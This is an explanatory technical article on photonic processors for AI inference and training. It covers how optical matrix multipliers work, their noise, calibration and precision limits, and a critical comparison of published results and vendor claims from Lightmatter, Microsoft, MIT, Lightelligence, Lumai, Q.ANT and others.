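The grid is the easiest of the three main designs to understand. Each input beam splits and passes through one column of modulators, each of which holds one weight. A detector at the end of each row adds up the light that gets through. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid with nine inputs and three outputs that fits in a standard server rack.

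The small layer from earlier has weights (1, −2) and (3, 1), inputs 2 and 3, and correct outputs −4 and 9. Dividing the inputs by 3 gives brightnesses of 0.667 and 1. Dividing the weights by 6 puts them between −0.5 and 0.5. An extra reference row lets through half the light everywhere, and each scaled weight is the fraction of light its modulator lets through minus the reference's 0.5. The weight −2 becomes −0.333, so its modulator lets through 0.5 − 0.333 = 0.167 of the light.

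| Row | Modulator for input 1 | Modulator for input 2 | Light at the detector | Minus the reference | Times 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.611 | −0.222 | −4 |
| Output 2 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.500 | 9 |
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.833 | | |

Electronics carry out the steps in the last two columns. Multiplying by 18 undoes the divisions by 3 and by 6. Splitting the light among the rows dims them all equally, so it changes only this final factor.

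The modulators all work at once, so a grid with n rows and n columns does n² multiplications in one step, however large n is, as long as enough light reaches the detectors.

Using multiple wavelengths can help in two ways. Meyer and colleagues put the inputs on different wavelengths so that the beams add at the detector without interfering, which makes the sum reliable but not faster. A grid can also carry several sets of inputs at once, each on its own wavelengths, and separate the results at the end. The team calculates that a 32-by-32 grid carrying four sets, at a billion steps per second, would reach 2 × 32 × 32 × 4 × 10⁹, or 8.2 trillion, operations per second. A chip whose specification lists many wavelengths is therefore not necessarily faster.

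Commercial grids differ in how much of the computation they do with light. The Singapore company Lightelligence's grid is 64 by 64 and accepts only fully dark or fully lit inputs, according to Dumé's *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (2025). Meyer and colleagues describe both that chip and Lightmatter's as hybrids that add the products electronically.

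### A mesh of interferometers

A mesh uses interference instead of dimming. Its building block, the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, takes in two beams, mixes them, delays one slightly, usually with a tiny heater, and mixes them again. The delay sets how much of each beam leaves by each exit. At one setting, for example, the block multiplies by this matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 \\ 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

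The total brightness, the sum of the squares, is 1.25 before and after, because the block only redistributes light. A mesh of such blocks can multiply by any larger matrix that conserves total brightness, called a unitary matrix. Most weight matrices aren't unitary, so they need two meshes with a column of modulators between them.

In *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training*, Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues (2022) used 15 interferometers for each 6-by-6 matrix. An N-by-N unitary matrix generally requires N(N−1)/2 interferometers, or 2,016 for a 64-by-64 mesh. *Programmable recirculating bricks mesh architecture for photonic neural networks* (2026) proposes sending light through the same components repeatedly, so that their number grows only in proportion to N.

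As in a grid, the whole product is ready as soon as the light has crossed the chip. But the weights are harder to set because each heater affects many entries of the matrix at once, whereas each weight in a grid has its own modulator.

Meshes also lose light at every stage. If light passes through 100 interferometers and each loses 2.3% of it, about 10% is left at the end. If each loses 6.7%, about 0.1% is left. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* concludes that meshes larger than 100 by 100 are feasible only with very low-loss components. The MIT chip did well on this measure, as about a tenth of the light got through the connection from the fibre and 91 layers of components.

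### Lenses and open space

Free-space systems use lenses instead of a flat chip, because lenses can spread and gather thousands of beams at once. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) describes a system in which a display shows the inputs as bright pixels, copied so that each weight gets its own pixel. The light passes through a second screen, whose pixels act as modulators and hold the weights. Lenses then focus the light from all the pixels that belong to one output onto a single detector. The system handled up to 505,521 weights in one pass, equivalent to a 711-by-711 matrix, but none of the numbers could be negative.

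In *Fully reconfigurable coherent optical vector-matrix multiplication*, Spall, Guo and colleagues (2020) used the phase of light to represent negative numbers, with vectors of up to 56 entries. Spall and Guo now work at the British company Lumai, which reports a matrix size of up to 2,048 by 2,048 in *Designed for the Inference Era*, with precision equivalent to 4-bit or 8-bit integers.

A paper by researchers from Lumai and the National University of Singapore works out what such a size could do. Bagchi, Pietrak and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode*, model a machine in which lenses spread each of 2,048 input beams along one row of tiny mirrors. The mirrors hold the weights, and another lens adds up each column. Peak speed depends on the number of wavelengths N, the width of the matrix D and the number of input vectors per second f:

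$$P = 2\,N\,D^2 f$$

With one wavelength and 8 billion vectors a second, the machine would perform 67 quadrillion operations per second, nearly four times the 8-bit rating of a Rubin GPU. Eight wavelengths would give 537 quadrillion. Nobody has built this machine, and its 2,048-by-2,048 size is a design target in the paper.

The D² in the formula also has a drawback, because each beam has to light 2,048 mirrors and each mirror gets about a two-thousandth of its light. Raising the speed leaves less light for each number too. Extra wavelengths avoid this problem, but each needs its own modulators and detectors.

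### What light does badly

Light is hard to store because it doesn't stay in one place, so the weights sit in electronic memory and the optical part holds a temporary copy as voltages, heater settings or mirror positions. Changing that copy is often slow. Meyer and colleagues' rack takes 62 milliseconds to load its 27 weights, long enough to process 62 million input vectors. Most of the delay comes from the control electronics, so a better design could shorten it.

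Slow loading matters because real layers are much bigger than the hardware. The last layer of the team's larger network has 81,920 weights, so it needs at least 3,035 loads, which take just over three minutes. The machine has to process many images with each set of weights before it loads the next, or it will spend nearly all its time loading. Bagchi and colleagues chose their task because a language model processes every earlier token in a text with the same weights. They also give each optical unit two sets of mirrors, so one can load while the other computes. The part of one layer that they moved to optics would still need 72 units for a model with 175 billion weights.

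A photonic chip can change weights quickly if it does its multiplications one at a time instead of in parallel. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a chip with only two modulators, in series, and a receiver that adds up the light over time. The chip updates its weight 60 billion times a second and does one multiplication and one addition per update, for a total of 120 billion operations per second.

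Nonlinear steps are hard because beams of light pass through each other almost without effect. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* quotes Bandyopadhyay as saying that forcing them to interact takes a lot of power. The MIT team instead sends a little of the light to a photodetector, whose current changes how much of the rest a small neighboring ring transmits. The fraction transmitted therefore depends on the light's brightness, and the signal passes through three layers without being converted to digital numbers.

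Microsoft's machine, described in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025), does the nonlinear step in analogue electronics instead. Light from 16 tiny LEDs passes through 256 weights to 16 detectors. The electronics apply the nonlinear step to the detector voltages, and the result drives the LEDs again. One round takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the signal settles after about nine rounds. But to recognize handwritten digits, the machine needs a digital program to first reduce each image from 784 numbers to 16. That program has 12,544 weights, about 49 times as many as the optical part.

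High precision is difficult partly because light comes in photons, which arrive at random. If a detector receives an average of 10,000 photons per measurement, a single count will typically be off by about 100, or 1%. Reducing the error to 0.5% takes 40,000 photons, so each extra bit of precision needs four times as much light. *LightIN*, a 2026 paper on a programmable mesh, reports 6.22 bits on matrices no larger than 4 by 4.

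### One layer from memory and back

The rack from Meyer and colleagues shows how much of the work stays electronic. A layer goes through it like this:

1. **Memory.** An ordinary computer stores the weights and inputs and cuts the matrix into blocks that fit the grid.
2. **Weight converters.** Software looks up the voltage for each weight, and slow digital-to-analogue converters apply these voltages to the chip.
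3. **Input converters.** A programmable chip streams the inputs to fast converters at 4 billion samples per second, using four samples for each number.
4. **Light.** A laser supplies several wavelengths, and the modulators set the inputs and multiply them by the weights.
5. **Detectors.** Photodiodes add up the light. Amplifiers turn the small currents into voltages, and analogue-to-digital converters measure them 2 billion times a second.
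6. **Back to memory.** The computer adds up the results from the different blocks, corrects the scale, applies the nonlinear step and stores the outputs for the next layer.

Only step 4 and the start of step 5 are optical, but the photonic chip performed 97.5% of the operations for a small network and 99% for a larger one, because nearly all the operations are in the matrix multiplications. A company can accurately describe its system either way. Lightmatter's processor has about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. Lumai's system also uses a digital subsystem for everything except the matrix multiplications, according to the company's Xianxin Guo (2026) in *Light Always Wins*.

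Larger grids perform more multiplications per converter. Doubling n doubles the number of inputs and outputs but quadruples the number of multiplications, which is the main reason designers want large matrices despite the loss of light.

### Noise, heat and calibration

Optical results contain both random and systematic errors. Meyer and colleagues measured a total error of 19.4% when their chip did each multiplication once. At that level, outputs of −4 and 9 would each be off by about 1.4, so the chip might return −2.6 and 7.6. Averaging four runs should halve a purely random error, to 9.7%, but the measured error was 10.9%. With many more runs, the error levelled off at about 3%, most of which the team attributes to slightly wrong weights.

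Systematic errors are worse for big matrices. When the computer adds up K blocks, random errors partly cancel out and grow with the square root of K, about as fast as the answer. Systematic errors can all have the same sign, in which case they grow in proportion to K. With 100 blocks, random errors grow tenfold and systematic ones up to a hundredfold. Running just the largest layer of the bigger network digitally raised its accuracy by 6%.

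Manufacturing causes some of these errors. No two components are identical, and the team lost about a fifth of the light just from gluing the optical fibres to the chip. Heat causes others, because warming a component changes how light travels through it. In a mesh, the heaters that set the weights also warm neighbouring components. If a heater passes on 5% of its effect, shifting the light in one path by half a cycle (180 degrees) also shifts the light in the next path by 9 degrees.

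To correct this, engineers measure how strongly each heater affects each path and record the results in a table called the crosstalk matrix. Software then calculates the heater settings that together produce the right phases. The measuring is laborious. *Effective programming of a photonic processor with complex interferometric structure* (2025) fits 30 unknown numbers for a processor with three adjustable phases. Engineers also can't test every part of a mesh separately. *Local Variance-Based Calibration of Programmable Photonic Interferometer Meshes* (2026) reports that they can reach only 14 of the 28 interferometers independently in a common 8-by-8 design.

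Calibration makes photonic chips more accurate. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues programmed 500 random matrices into a chip and scored how closely it reproduced them, where 1 is perfect. The average score rose from 0.900 to 0.987 when they corrected for component errors, losses and heat.

A calibration can go out of date, though. The rack's average error hardly changed over two hours, which is reassuring, but two hours is a short test for data centre hardware. Lightmatter uses dedicated circuits to continuously stabilize each of its million photonic components.

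A chip's components affect how much stabilizing it needs. Falkenberg (2026), in *Comparative Robustness of Mach–Zehnder and Microring Photonic Matrix Multipliers*, simulated interferometers and microrings, which are small loops that respond to particular wavelengths. Without disturbances, the two were equally accurate on each of two image networks, so a fair comparison has to include laser noise and heat.

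### Sharing a scale among numbers

Even a stable analogue processor represents small numbers poorly when they share a scale with much larger ones. Suppose a layer's largest weight is 10, and the hardware stores weights as 8-bit numbers with 127 equal steps between 0 and 10. Each step is about 0.079, so the weights 0.02, −0.01 and 0.005 all round to zero.

Lightmatter's adaptive block floating-point format (ABFP) solves this by giving each short block of numbers its own scale. If those three weights form a block, their scale is 0.02. Dividing by it gives 1, −0.5 and 0.25, which 8 bits can represent with very little error. The processor scales each block of inputs in the same way, multiplies the scaled blocks in analogue form, and then multiplies the result by both scales digitally.

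A further problem arises at the output. Basumallik, Bunandar and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware*, calculate that adding up 128 products of 8-bit numbers takes about 22 bits to represent exactly. An 8-bit converter keeps only the top 8 and loses the rest. But positive and negative products usually cancel, so the sum rarely comes near its maximum and the top bits are mostly unused. The solution is to amplify the signal before it reaches the converter. The full calculation for one output is:

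$$y = \sum_j \frac{s^w_j\, s^x_j}{G}\; Q\!\left(G\, \hat{w}_j \cdot \hat{x}_j\right)$$

Here $\hat{w}_j$ and $\hat{x}_j$ are the scaled blocks of weights and inputs, $s^w_j$ and $s^x_j$ are their scales, G is the gain, and Q is the converter's rounding. Each doubling of G recovers one low-order bit but halves the largest value the converter can measure.

The table shows results for ResNet50, which classifies images, and BERT-Large, which answers questions about a text. All the analogue columns use 8-bit weights, inputs and outputs.

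| Network | Digital, 32 bits | Blocks of 8, no gain | Blocks of 128, no gain | Blocks of 128, gain of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (accuracy) | 76.1% | 75.7% | 0.7% | 75.2% |
| BERT-Large (F1 score) | 93.2 | 93.2 | 5.4 | 92.9 |

The effect of gain depends on block size. With blocks of 128, both networks are useless without gain. With blocks of 8, a gain of 8 ruins them because too many sums exceed the converter's range. Large blocks are worth using even though they need gain, because the hardware does 16 times as many multiplications per step with blocks of 128 as with blocks of 8.

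These results come from a software simulation with a simple kind of random noise, and Basumallik and colleagues caution that real hardware may behave differently. Lightmatter later built a processor that uses the format, but its accuracy on real networks has to be assessed separately.

### Training in software and loading the weights

Everything so far concerns inference. Training is harder for optical hardware because it means sending errors backwards through the network and changing the weights after every step. Most groups therefore train on ordinary computers and load the finished weights onto the chip.

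This can fail badly if the software doesn't match the hardware. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks*, compared three accuracies for free-space networks that sort pictures of clothing:

| Layers | Software-trained, in simulation | Software-trained, on the hardware | Trained on the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% | 44.0% | 86.5% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 52.4% | 91.0% |
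| 6 | 96.0% | 58.4% | 92.3% |
| 8 | 96.0% | 58.8% | 92.5% |

Better software can close much of this gap. Kalinin and colleagues trained their networks on a detailed simulation of their own machine, a "digital twin", and the machine then gave the same answer as the simulation for 99.8% of digit images. Meyer and colleagues added random errors to the weights and outputs during the last stage of training so that the network learned to tolerate them. This doesn't require a model of each chip. Similarly, Basumallik and colleagues measured the errors that ABFP causes in each layer and added random samples of them during training, which raised ResNet50's accuracy from 75.2% to 76.0%.

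### Measuring gradients in the device

To train a network on the hardware itself, researchers need the gradient, which measures how the network's error changes with each setting. Pai, Sun and colleagues measured it with light in *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks* (2022; published in *Science* in 2023).

The method takes three passes. The team sends the data forward through a mesh, then sends the error backward, and finally sends forward a combination of the two. At every heater, it measures the brightness in each pass. The gradient is:

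$$\text{gradient} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{sum}} - p_{\text{forward}} - p_{\text{backward}}\right)$$

This works because brightness is the square of amplitude. If the forward and backward waves have amplitudes of 3 and 2 and are in step, their combined brightness is 5 squared, or 25. Subtracting their separate brightnesses, 9 and 4, leaves 12, and half of that is 6, the product of the two amplitudes. Backpropagation needs such a product for each setting, and three brightness measurements provide it for all settings at once.

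In this tiny experiment, a single 4-by-4 mesh served as all three layers in turn and learned to separate two groups of points on a plane, using 200 training points. It reached 96% accuracy on test points from one pattern. On a harder pattern, training accuracy rose from 87% to 95% when the team replaced the measured phases with calculated ones, so small phase errors can impair training. The team obtained these accuracies by putting the trained settings into a computer model, not by running the test on the chip. Training took up to 31 hours because a computer did the nonlinear steps and a camera had to move around to read the brightness.

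Bandyopadhyay and colleagues used a cruder method that doesn't need backward light. They nudged all 132 of their chip's settings up or down at random, measured whether the error rose or fell, and adjusted the settings accordingly. Over many repetitions, these steps average out to the direction that reduces the error. The chip reached 92.7% accuracy on a vowel-recognition task, the same as a digital network with the same number of weights. However, each measurement gives only one number for all 132 settings, and Pai and colleagues argue that methods like this become inefficient for deep networks.

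### Training with forward light only

Xue and colleagues avoided backward light in a different way, by using a symmetrical optical system. In such a system, light sent backward from the output end has the same effect as light sent forward from the front. The team can therefore send both the data and the errors forward through the same hardware, without aligning a separate return path.

The large gains in the table above are relative to software training that ignored the hardware's flaws. The gap was much smaller against a hybrid method that ran the forward pass on the hardware and calculated the backward pass on a computer. In a separate test with a four-layer nonlinear network, the hybrid method reached 89.6% and fully forward training reached 93.0%. The networks in the table also had no nonlinear steps between their layers, so the extra layers added adjustable settings but not the usual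 benefits of depth.

Electronics still calculated the errors and gradients and loaded the data. The screens that held the data and weights could update only 60 times a second, so the claim that this method will train faster than GPUs depends on faster components.

More recently, researchers have tried to avoid sending errors through the whole network. *Programmable Optical Spectrum Shapers as Computing Primitives for Accelerating Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) trains each layer separately with its own measure of success, so researchers can treat the layer as a black box. This gave 88.54% accuracy on an image task. *Bio-inspired backpropagation-free training for optical neural networks* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives each layer its own target, so forward and backward light no longer need to match precisely.

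## Checking what photonic processors have run

Photonic processors have sorted images, written text and played Atari games. These results are hard to compare, because light did nearly all the arithmetic in some systems and only a small part of it in others. Four questions help to sort them out:

1. Does light compute, or does it only carry data? A beam that takes numbers from one GPU to another delivers them unchanged, and the GPUs still do the arithmetic.
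2. What share of the operations was optical? The count should cover every layer, including digital layers before and after the optical part.
3. Did the whole model run on the hardware? Some teams run a small version on the machine and simulate the large one on GPUs.
4. What accuracy did a digital machine reach? The fairest comparison uses the same network and the same test data.

The Heidelberg group that built the rack with a nine-by-three grid answers all four questions. Light did nearly all the operations in both of the group's test networks. Going by the layer sizes that Meyer and colleagues list, the smaller network has about 20,000 weights and the larger about 212,000. When the rack averaged repeated runs, the smaller network recognized 98.1% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set, close to its digital version. In the faster single-run mode, it recognized 91%. The larger network,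 which sorts small colour photographs into ten categories, reached 72.0% accuracy, clearly below its digital version. That figure comes from only 400 photographs, so the true accuracy could easily be four points higher or lower.

### Light that only carries data

Headline writers often use "optical chip" both for chips that compute with light and for chips that use light only to move data. Zhang (2026), in *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough*, describes a system from Peking University that sped up AI inference more than 100 times with a ninth of the usual computing resources. But the arithmetic ran on FPGAs, electronic chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. The optical part converts electrical signals to light and back at 400 gigabits per second so the FPGAs can exchange data quickly.

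This is useful if the chips would otherwise be waiting for each other. The team also used specially designed algorithms, so running the same algorithms over electrical links would show how much of the gain came from the optical links.

Lightmatter has also turned towards carrying data. Its founder, Nick Harris, opened the announcement of its photonic processor by writing that the problem to solve today is "interconnecting millions of chips", and that the company is fully committed to it. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Lightmatter's recent products as overwhelmingly interconnects. One, the Passage M1000, carries 114 terabits per second. That is about 14 terabytes per second, somewhat less than a single Rubin GPU reads from its own memory.

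The roadmap in Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* lists interconnect products for 2026, 2027 and 2028 onwards. Photonic computing appears under "2030+", a decade after the company first presented its photonic accelerator, Envise.

An optical link is an easier product because it carries digital data, which tolerates small disturbances far better than analogue arithmetic does, and because it makes a customer's GPUs more useful instead of competing with them. Lightmatter's choice therefore doesn't show that computing with light will fail, though it suggests that one of the companies furthest along expects no large market for it this decade.

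### Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter's processor, which the company presented in *Nature* in April 2025, has run the widest range of standard networks. These include ResNet for images, BERT for language, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, a network that outlines animals in photographs, and NanoGPT, a small text generator trained on Shakespeare. Dumé writes that the team used the device to generate literary texts, probably meaning NanoGPT, which is tiny compared with a commercial chatbot.

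The networks ran without modification, so this is stronger evidence than a demonstration with a network designed for the hardware. Lightmatter says their accuracy approaches that of 32-bit digital systems without retraining, but checking this requires a figure for each network. In the company's earlier simulation of its number format, ResNet50 lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with blocks of 128 numbers and a gain of 8. A similar loss on the processor would not be surprising, because its four cores are also 128 wide.

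The company's own descriptions can mislead readers about how much of the computation is optical. *Building What Comes Next* describes the computation as "No transistors switching. No electrons moving", but in this design electronics add up the products.

The advertised time for one matrix-vector product, 200 picoseconds, probably covers only the passage through the photonic part. The processor's total speed implies one step every 2 nanoseconds, which is ten times as long. Each of the four cores performs 128 × 128 multiplications and as many additions per step, so together they do 131,072 operations. At 65.5 trillion operations per second, the processor completes 500 million steps per second.

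### Microsoft's small machine and its large simulation

Microsoft's analog optical computer holds 256 weights at a time. For a bigger network, Kalinin and colleagues ran 16 blocks of 256 weights one after another, which gives 4,096. They compared the results with digital networks of the same size:

| Network | Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, with no nonlinear step | 92.5% | 84.5% |
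| Digital, 256 weights in the middle layer | 94.4% | 85.6% |
| Optical, 256 weights | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Digital, 4,096 weights | 96.5% | 87.4% |
| Optical, 4,096 weights | 97.7% | 89.0% |

The optical machine did slightly better than the digital network each time, though the result for 4,096 weights is the better of two training runs. The optical machine passes the data through the middle layer about nine times and the digital networks only once, so the gain may come from the repetition rather than the light.

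The top row matters more because it shows that a purely digital program without a nonlinear step already gets 92.5% of the digits right. Most of the accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the optical machine. The digital layers hold about 50 times as many weights as the optical part, so light did only about 15% of the multiplications, even counting all nine passes.

The team measured how much the optical weights contributed by replacing the trained digital input layer with a random one. The small network then recognized 70.5% of the digits with the optical weights on and 53.4% with them off, a difference of about 17 points. In the larger network, the optical weights raised accuracy by less than 2 points, from 90.0% to 91.7%.

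The measured speed depends on which steps are timed. The signal can settle in 180 nanoseconds, but the team waited 2.5 microseconds and then sampled the result for another 6.4 microseconds. Together, the wait and the sampling took about 50 times as long as the settling time.

The machine also solves optimization problems, again on a small scale. In one test it chose which of 46 financial transactions between 37 parties to settle, and it found the best answer. To fit the hardware, the team split the problem into pieces with seven variables each. Some smaller cases, based on real settlement data, had eight variables. If all eight were yes-or-no choices, a laptop could check all 256 combinations. The team ran a brain-scan problem with more than 200,000 variables only in simulation, on a digital twin of the machine.

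The same is true of language models. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* states that the group used GPUs to train a billion-parameter language model, "beyond what is running on hardware today", with a structure that a much larger optical machine could run. In IBM's *Computing with light offers two paths forward for AI*, a researcher on the project acknowledges that the hardware is small but is encouraged by the twin, which matches it by better than 99%.

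The twin's near-perfect agreement with the machine on digits fell to 88% with the random input layer. That layer produced inputs that were more alike, which the machine distinguished less reliably. High agreement on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the twin would match the machine on a harder one, and weaker still for a model with about four million times as many weights. Kalinin and colleagues expect a machine for 100 million to 2 billion weights to need 50 to 1,000 optical modules, none of which exist yet in the required miniature form.

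### MIT's chip

The MIT chip, by contrast, ran nearly all of its network in optics, but the network was tiny. It had 132 settings and only had to identify a spoken vowel from six numbers describing the sound's main resonant frequencies. The results appeared in *Nature Photonics* in late 2024. According to MIT EECS, the laboratory's earlier chip, from 2017, had to send its data to a digital processor for every nonlinear step.

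The chip matched a digital model's 92.7% accuracy, but on only 294 test sounds. Either score could be off by about three points, so the two may differ modestly. The digital model fitted the 540 training sounds perfectly, while the chip reached 96%. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that noise in the hardware helps to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorizes its examples instead of learning a general rule, but the chip scored no higher than the digital model on the test sounds.

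The university's announcement says the chip finished in under half a nanosecond. That figure comes from an estimate that light takes 435 picoseconds to cross the chip. It leaves out the time to set the six inputs, which the chip does with slow heaters, and the time to convert the answer into digital numbers. Much of that extra time could disappear for a sensor whose signal already arrives as light, and the team names laser-based distance sensing and telecommunications as likely uses. For data in ordinary memory, half a nanosecond is a small part of the total time.

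### Lightelligence's optimization machine

Lightelligence's accelerator, PACE (Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine), appeared in the same issue of *Nature* as Lightmatter's but does a different job. It searches for good solutions to problems such as max-cut, which involves dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three links.

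PACE works on a list of up to 64 zeros and ones, which can record which of two groups each point is in. It uses light to multiply the list by the table of links, which gives the number of neighbours each point has in group 1. Electronics then compare each result with a threshold and can move a point with too many neighbours in group 1 to group 0. PACE repeats these steps with the new list until it stops changing. Lightelligence's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026) adds that controlled noise helps the machine find better solutions.

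Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* reports that the optical multiplication takes 150 picoseconds, but each input must first be read from electronic memory and passed through a converter. The chip does perform arithmetic with light, but on one-bit inputs, and its success at max-cut is little evidence that it could run a language model.

Two reports give different comparisons for the main speed claim. Dumé writes that PACE solves an Ising problem (a close relative of max-cut) in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light* also gives a figure of 500, but for the reduction in delay compared with small photonic circuits or single components. Beating a GPU would matter far more than beating other photonic prototypes, so the comparison is worth checking in the *Nature* paper before repeating the figure.

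The five-nanosecond figure looks doubtful too. The method relies on repeated passes, and Dumé also reports that each pass takes a few nanoseconds. Five nanoseconds would allow only one or two passes, so the figure more likely describes a single pass than a whole solution.

To its credit, the company measured the complete system instead of extrapolating from a small part, and it quotes a reviewer who praised this. PACE is also an old design, from 2021. Lightelligence followed it in March 2025 with a plug-in card that has a 128-by-128 grid. The company says the card has run complex commercial models and beaten GPUs on delay in "specific algorithms", but it doesn't name those algorithms.

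### Chips with part of the calculation built in

Some research chips are fast because the calculation is built into their physical structure, which transforms light as it spreads through a fixed pattern in the material. Meyer and colleagues say such designs can be remarkably fast and efficient, but typically perform one fixed transformation and support few operations. A buyer would need to know whether the chip can load a different network.

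Taichi, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, combines fixed structures with an adjustable mesh. It recognized handwritten characters from 1,623 categories with about 92% accuracy and generated some simple content. That is a harder test than telling ten digits apart, but it is nothing like general intelligence, despite the title of the 2024 paper, "Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence".

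OFE2, also from Tsinghua, only extracts features, such as the edges in an image. An electronic network then makes the final decision, so the score measures the combined system. LightGen, a Chinese chip from late 2025, generates images. Image generation has no single correct output, so the fair test is to rate its images against those of a digital generator trained on the same pictures. The University of Sydney's nanophotonic classifier (2026) has the narrowest task because it only has to pick one label from a fixed list.

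### Lumai's Iris Nova

The largest claim comes from the British company Lumai (2026), which announced on 28 April 2026 that its Iris Nova server runs the standard language models Llama 8B and Llama 70B in real time. These have 8 and 70 billion weights, and the larger has about 330,000 times as many as the biggest network on the Heidelberg rack. If light does most of the arithmetic at normal accuracy, this is far ahead of every other result here.

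Lumai describes Nova as a hybrid whose optical engine performs "core mathematical operations". That wording could cover nearly every matrix multiplication in the model or only those in a few layers. The launch statement gives no figures for the share of computation done optically, tokens per second or accuracy. The trade publication ServerNews also noted, in *Lumai анонсировала «оптические» ИИ-серверы Iris с фотонными ускорителями инференса*, that the company had not disclosed technical details of its accelerators.

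Generating text in "real time" only requires keeping up with a reader, who takes in around five words, or roughly seven tokens, a second. At two operations per weight, producing seven tokens a second with Llama 70B takes about a trillion operations per second. Reading its 70 gigabytes of 8-bit weights once per token takes 490 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. A Rubin GPU has 39 times that bandwidth and thousands of times that arithmetic speed. Nothing suggests that Nova's digital half does almost all the work, but the real-time claim would be true even if it did.

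The largest matrix Lumai has reported, 2,048 by 2,048, holds about 4.2 million weights. At that size, one pass through Llama 70B would take some 16,700 loads, and a single engine would have to change its weights every 60 microseconds to finish in one second. The screens in the forward-only training experiments changed 60 times a second, and at that rate a pass would take more than four and a half minutes. Lumai must therefore have much faster modulators, use many engines at once, or send only part of the model through the light. The most useful thing it could publish is which of these it does.

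This also explains why Lumai is aiming for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the user's whole prompt. Every token in the prompt can use the same load of weights, so 16,700 loads may serve thousands of tokens. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Each new token needs all the loads again unless the server handles many users together. Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, a press release from November 2026, recommends Iris servers for prefill and silicon chips for decoding.

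The press release also advertises "50x higher processing speeds" without giving a baseline. Even if the 50 applies to all of prefill, the benefit to a user depends on the request:

| Request | Time on silicon alone | Time with prefill 50 times faster | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, long answer | 1 s prefill + 9 s decoding | 0.02 + 9 = 9.02 s | 1.1 times |
| Long document, short answer | 9 s prefill + 1 s decoding | 0.18 + 1 = 1.18 s | 8.5 times |

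The times on silicon are invented, but the pattern holds for any machine that speeds up only one stage. Prefill could still be a good market, since AI agents and document tools often process far more text than they generate.

### What ARIA will test

The first outside evidence should come from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder backed by the UK government. It will install a system of several Iris servers in its Scaling Inference Lab, which the non-profit CommonAI runs. The lab tests new hardware alongside today's systems on real workloads, in a commercial data centre with standard power, cooling and racks. Researchers will examine how useful the optical servers are and whether they could cut power use by 90%, as Lumai claims.

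This will be a much better test than a demonstration by the manufacturer. ARIA's chief science and technology officer, David Lewis, called Lumai's the most mature optical platform the agency had evaluated, and promised to test it "openly and independently". But ARIA describes itself as Lumai's partner, and Lumai's chief executive, Xianxin Guo, said the collaboration "validates our roadmap" when the deployment had only just been announced and had not yet produced results.

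The press release doesn't mention accuracy, which isn't guaranteed on analogue hardware. The lab could run the same Llama weights on Iris and on a GPU at the same precision, then compare their scores on standard tests and how often they produce the same next token. It could also turn off the optical engine and run that part of the work on the digital processors. If speed and power use hardly changed, the optical engine would be contributing little.

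### Another language model with an optical part

In November 2026, Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* announced that a photonic processor from Q.ANT, a Stuttgart competitor of Lumai, had run a language model together with an AMD GPU. The processor uses light to compute Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves of different frequencies. In the demonstration, these transforms replaced an attention layer, the part of a language model that compares tokens with one another.

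The swap changes the model because attention calculates how strongly tokens relate to each other for each new text, while a Fourier transform always mixes them in the same way. The modified model might be worse at some tasks, and the announcement gives no accuracy figures for either version. Q.ANT's software kit also lets developers test programs on a simulated processor, so it is worth checking whether a result from the kit came from a physical photonic processor or a simulated one. The company plans to sell systems with the new chip in the second half of 2027.

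### The systems compared

| System | What light does | What has run on the hardware | Accuracy against a digital machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg rack | Multiplies and adds, for 97.5–99% of operations | Image networks with up to 212,000 weights | Digits 98.1%, close to digital; photographs 72.0%, clearly lower |
| Lightmatter's processor | Multiplies; electronics add | ResNet, BERT, Atari games, a small text generator | "Approaching" 32-bit digital |
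| Microsoft's analog optical computer | Multiplies and adds, for about 15% of multiplications in the 256-weight digit test | Up to 4,096 weights, in 16 blocks | Digits 97.7%, against 96.5% |
| MIT's chip | Nearly everything between input and readout | A vowel network with 132 settings | 92.7% for both |
| Lightelligence's PACE | Multiplies one-bit inputs; electronics add and apply thresholds | Optimization problems | Does not apply |
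| Taichi | Multiplies and adds, partly in fixed structures | Recognition of 1,623 kinds of character | About 92%; needs a digital network of the same size |
| Lumai's Iris Nova | "Core mathematical operations"; share not stated | Llama 8B and 70B | Not stated |
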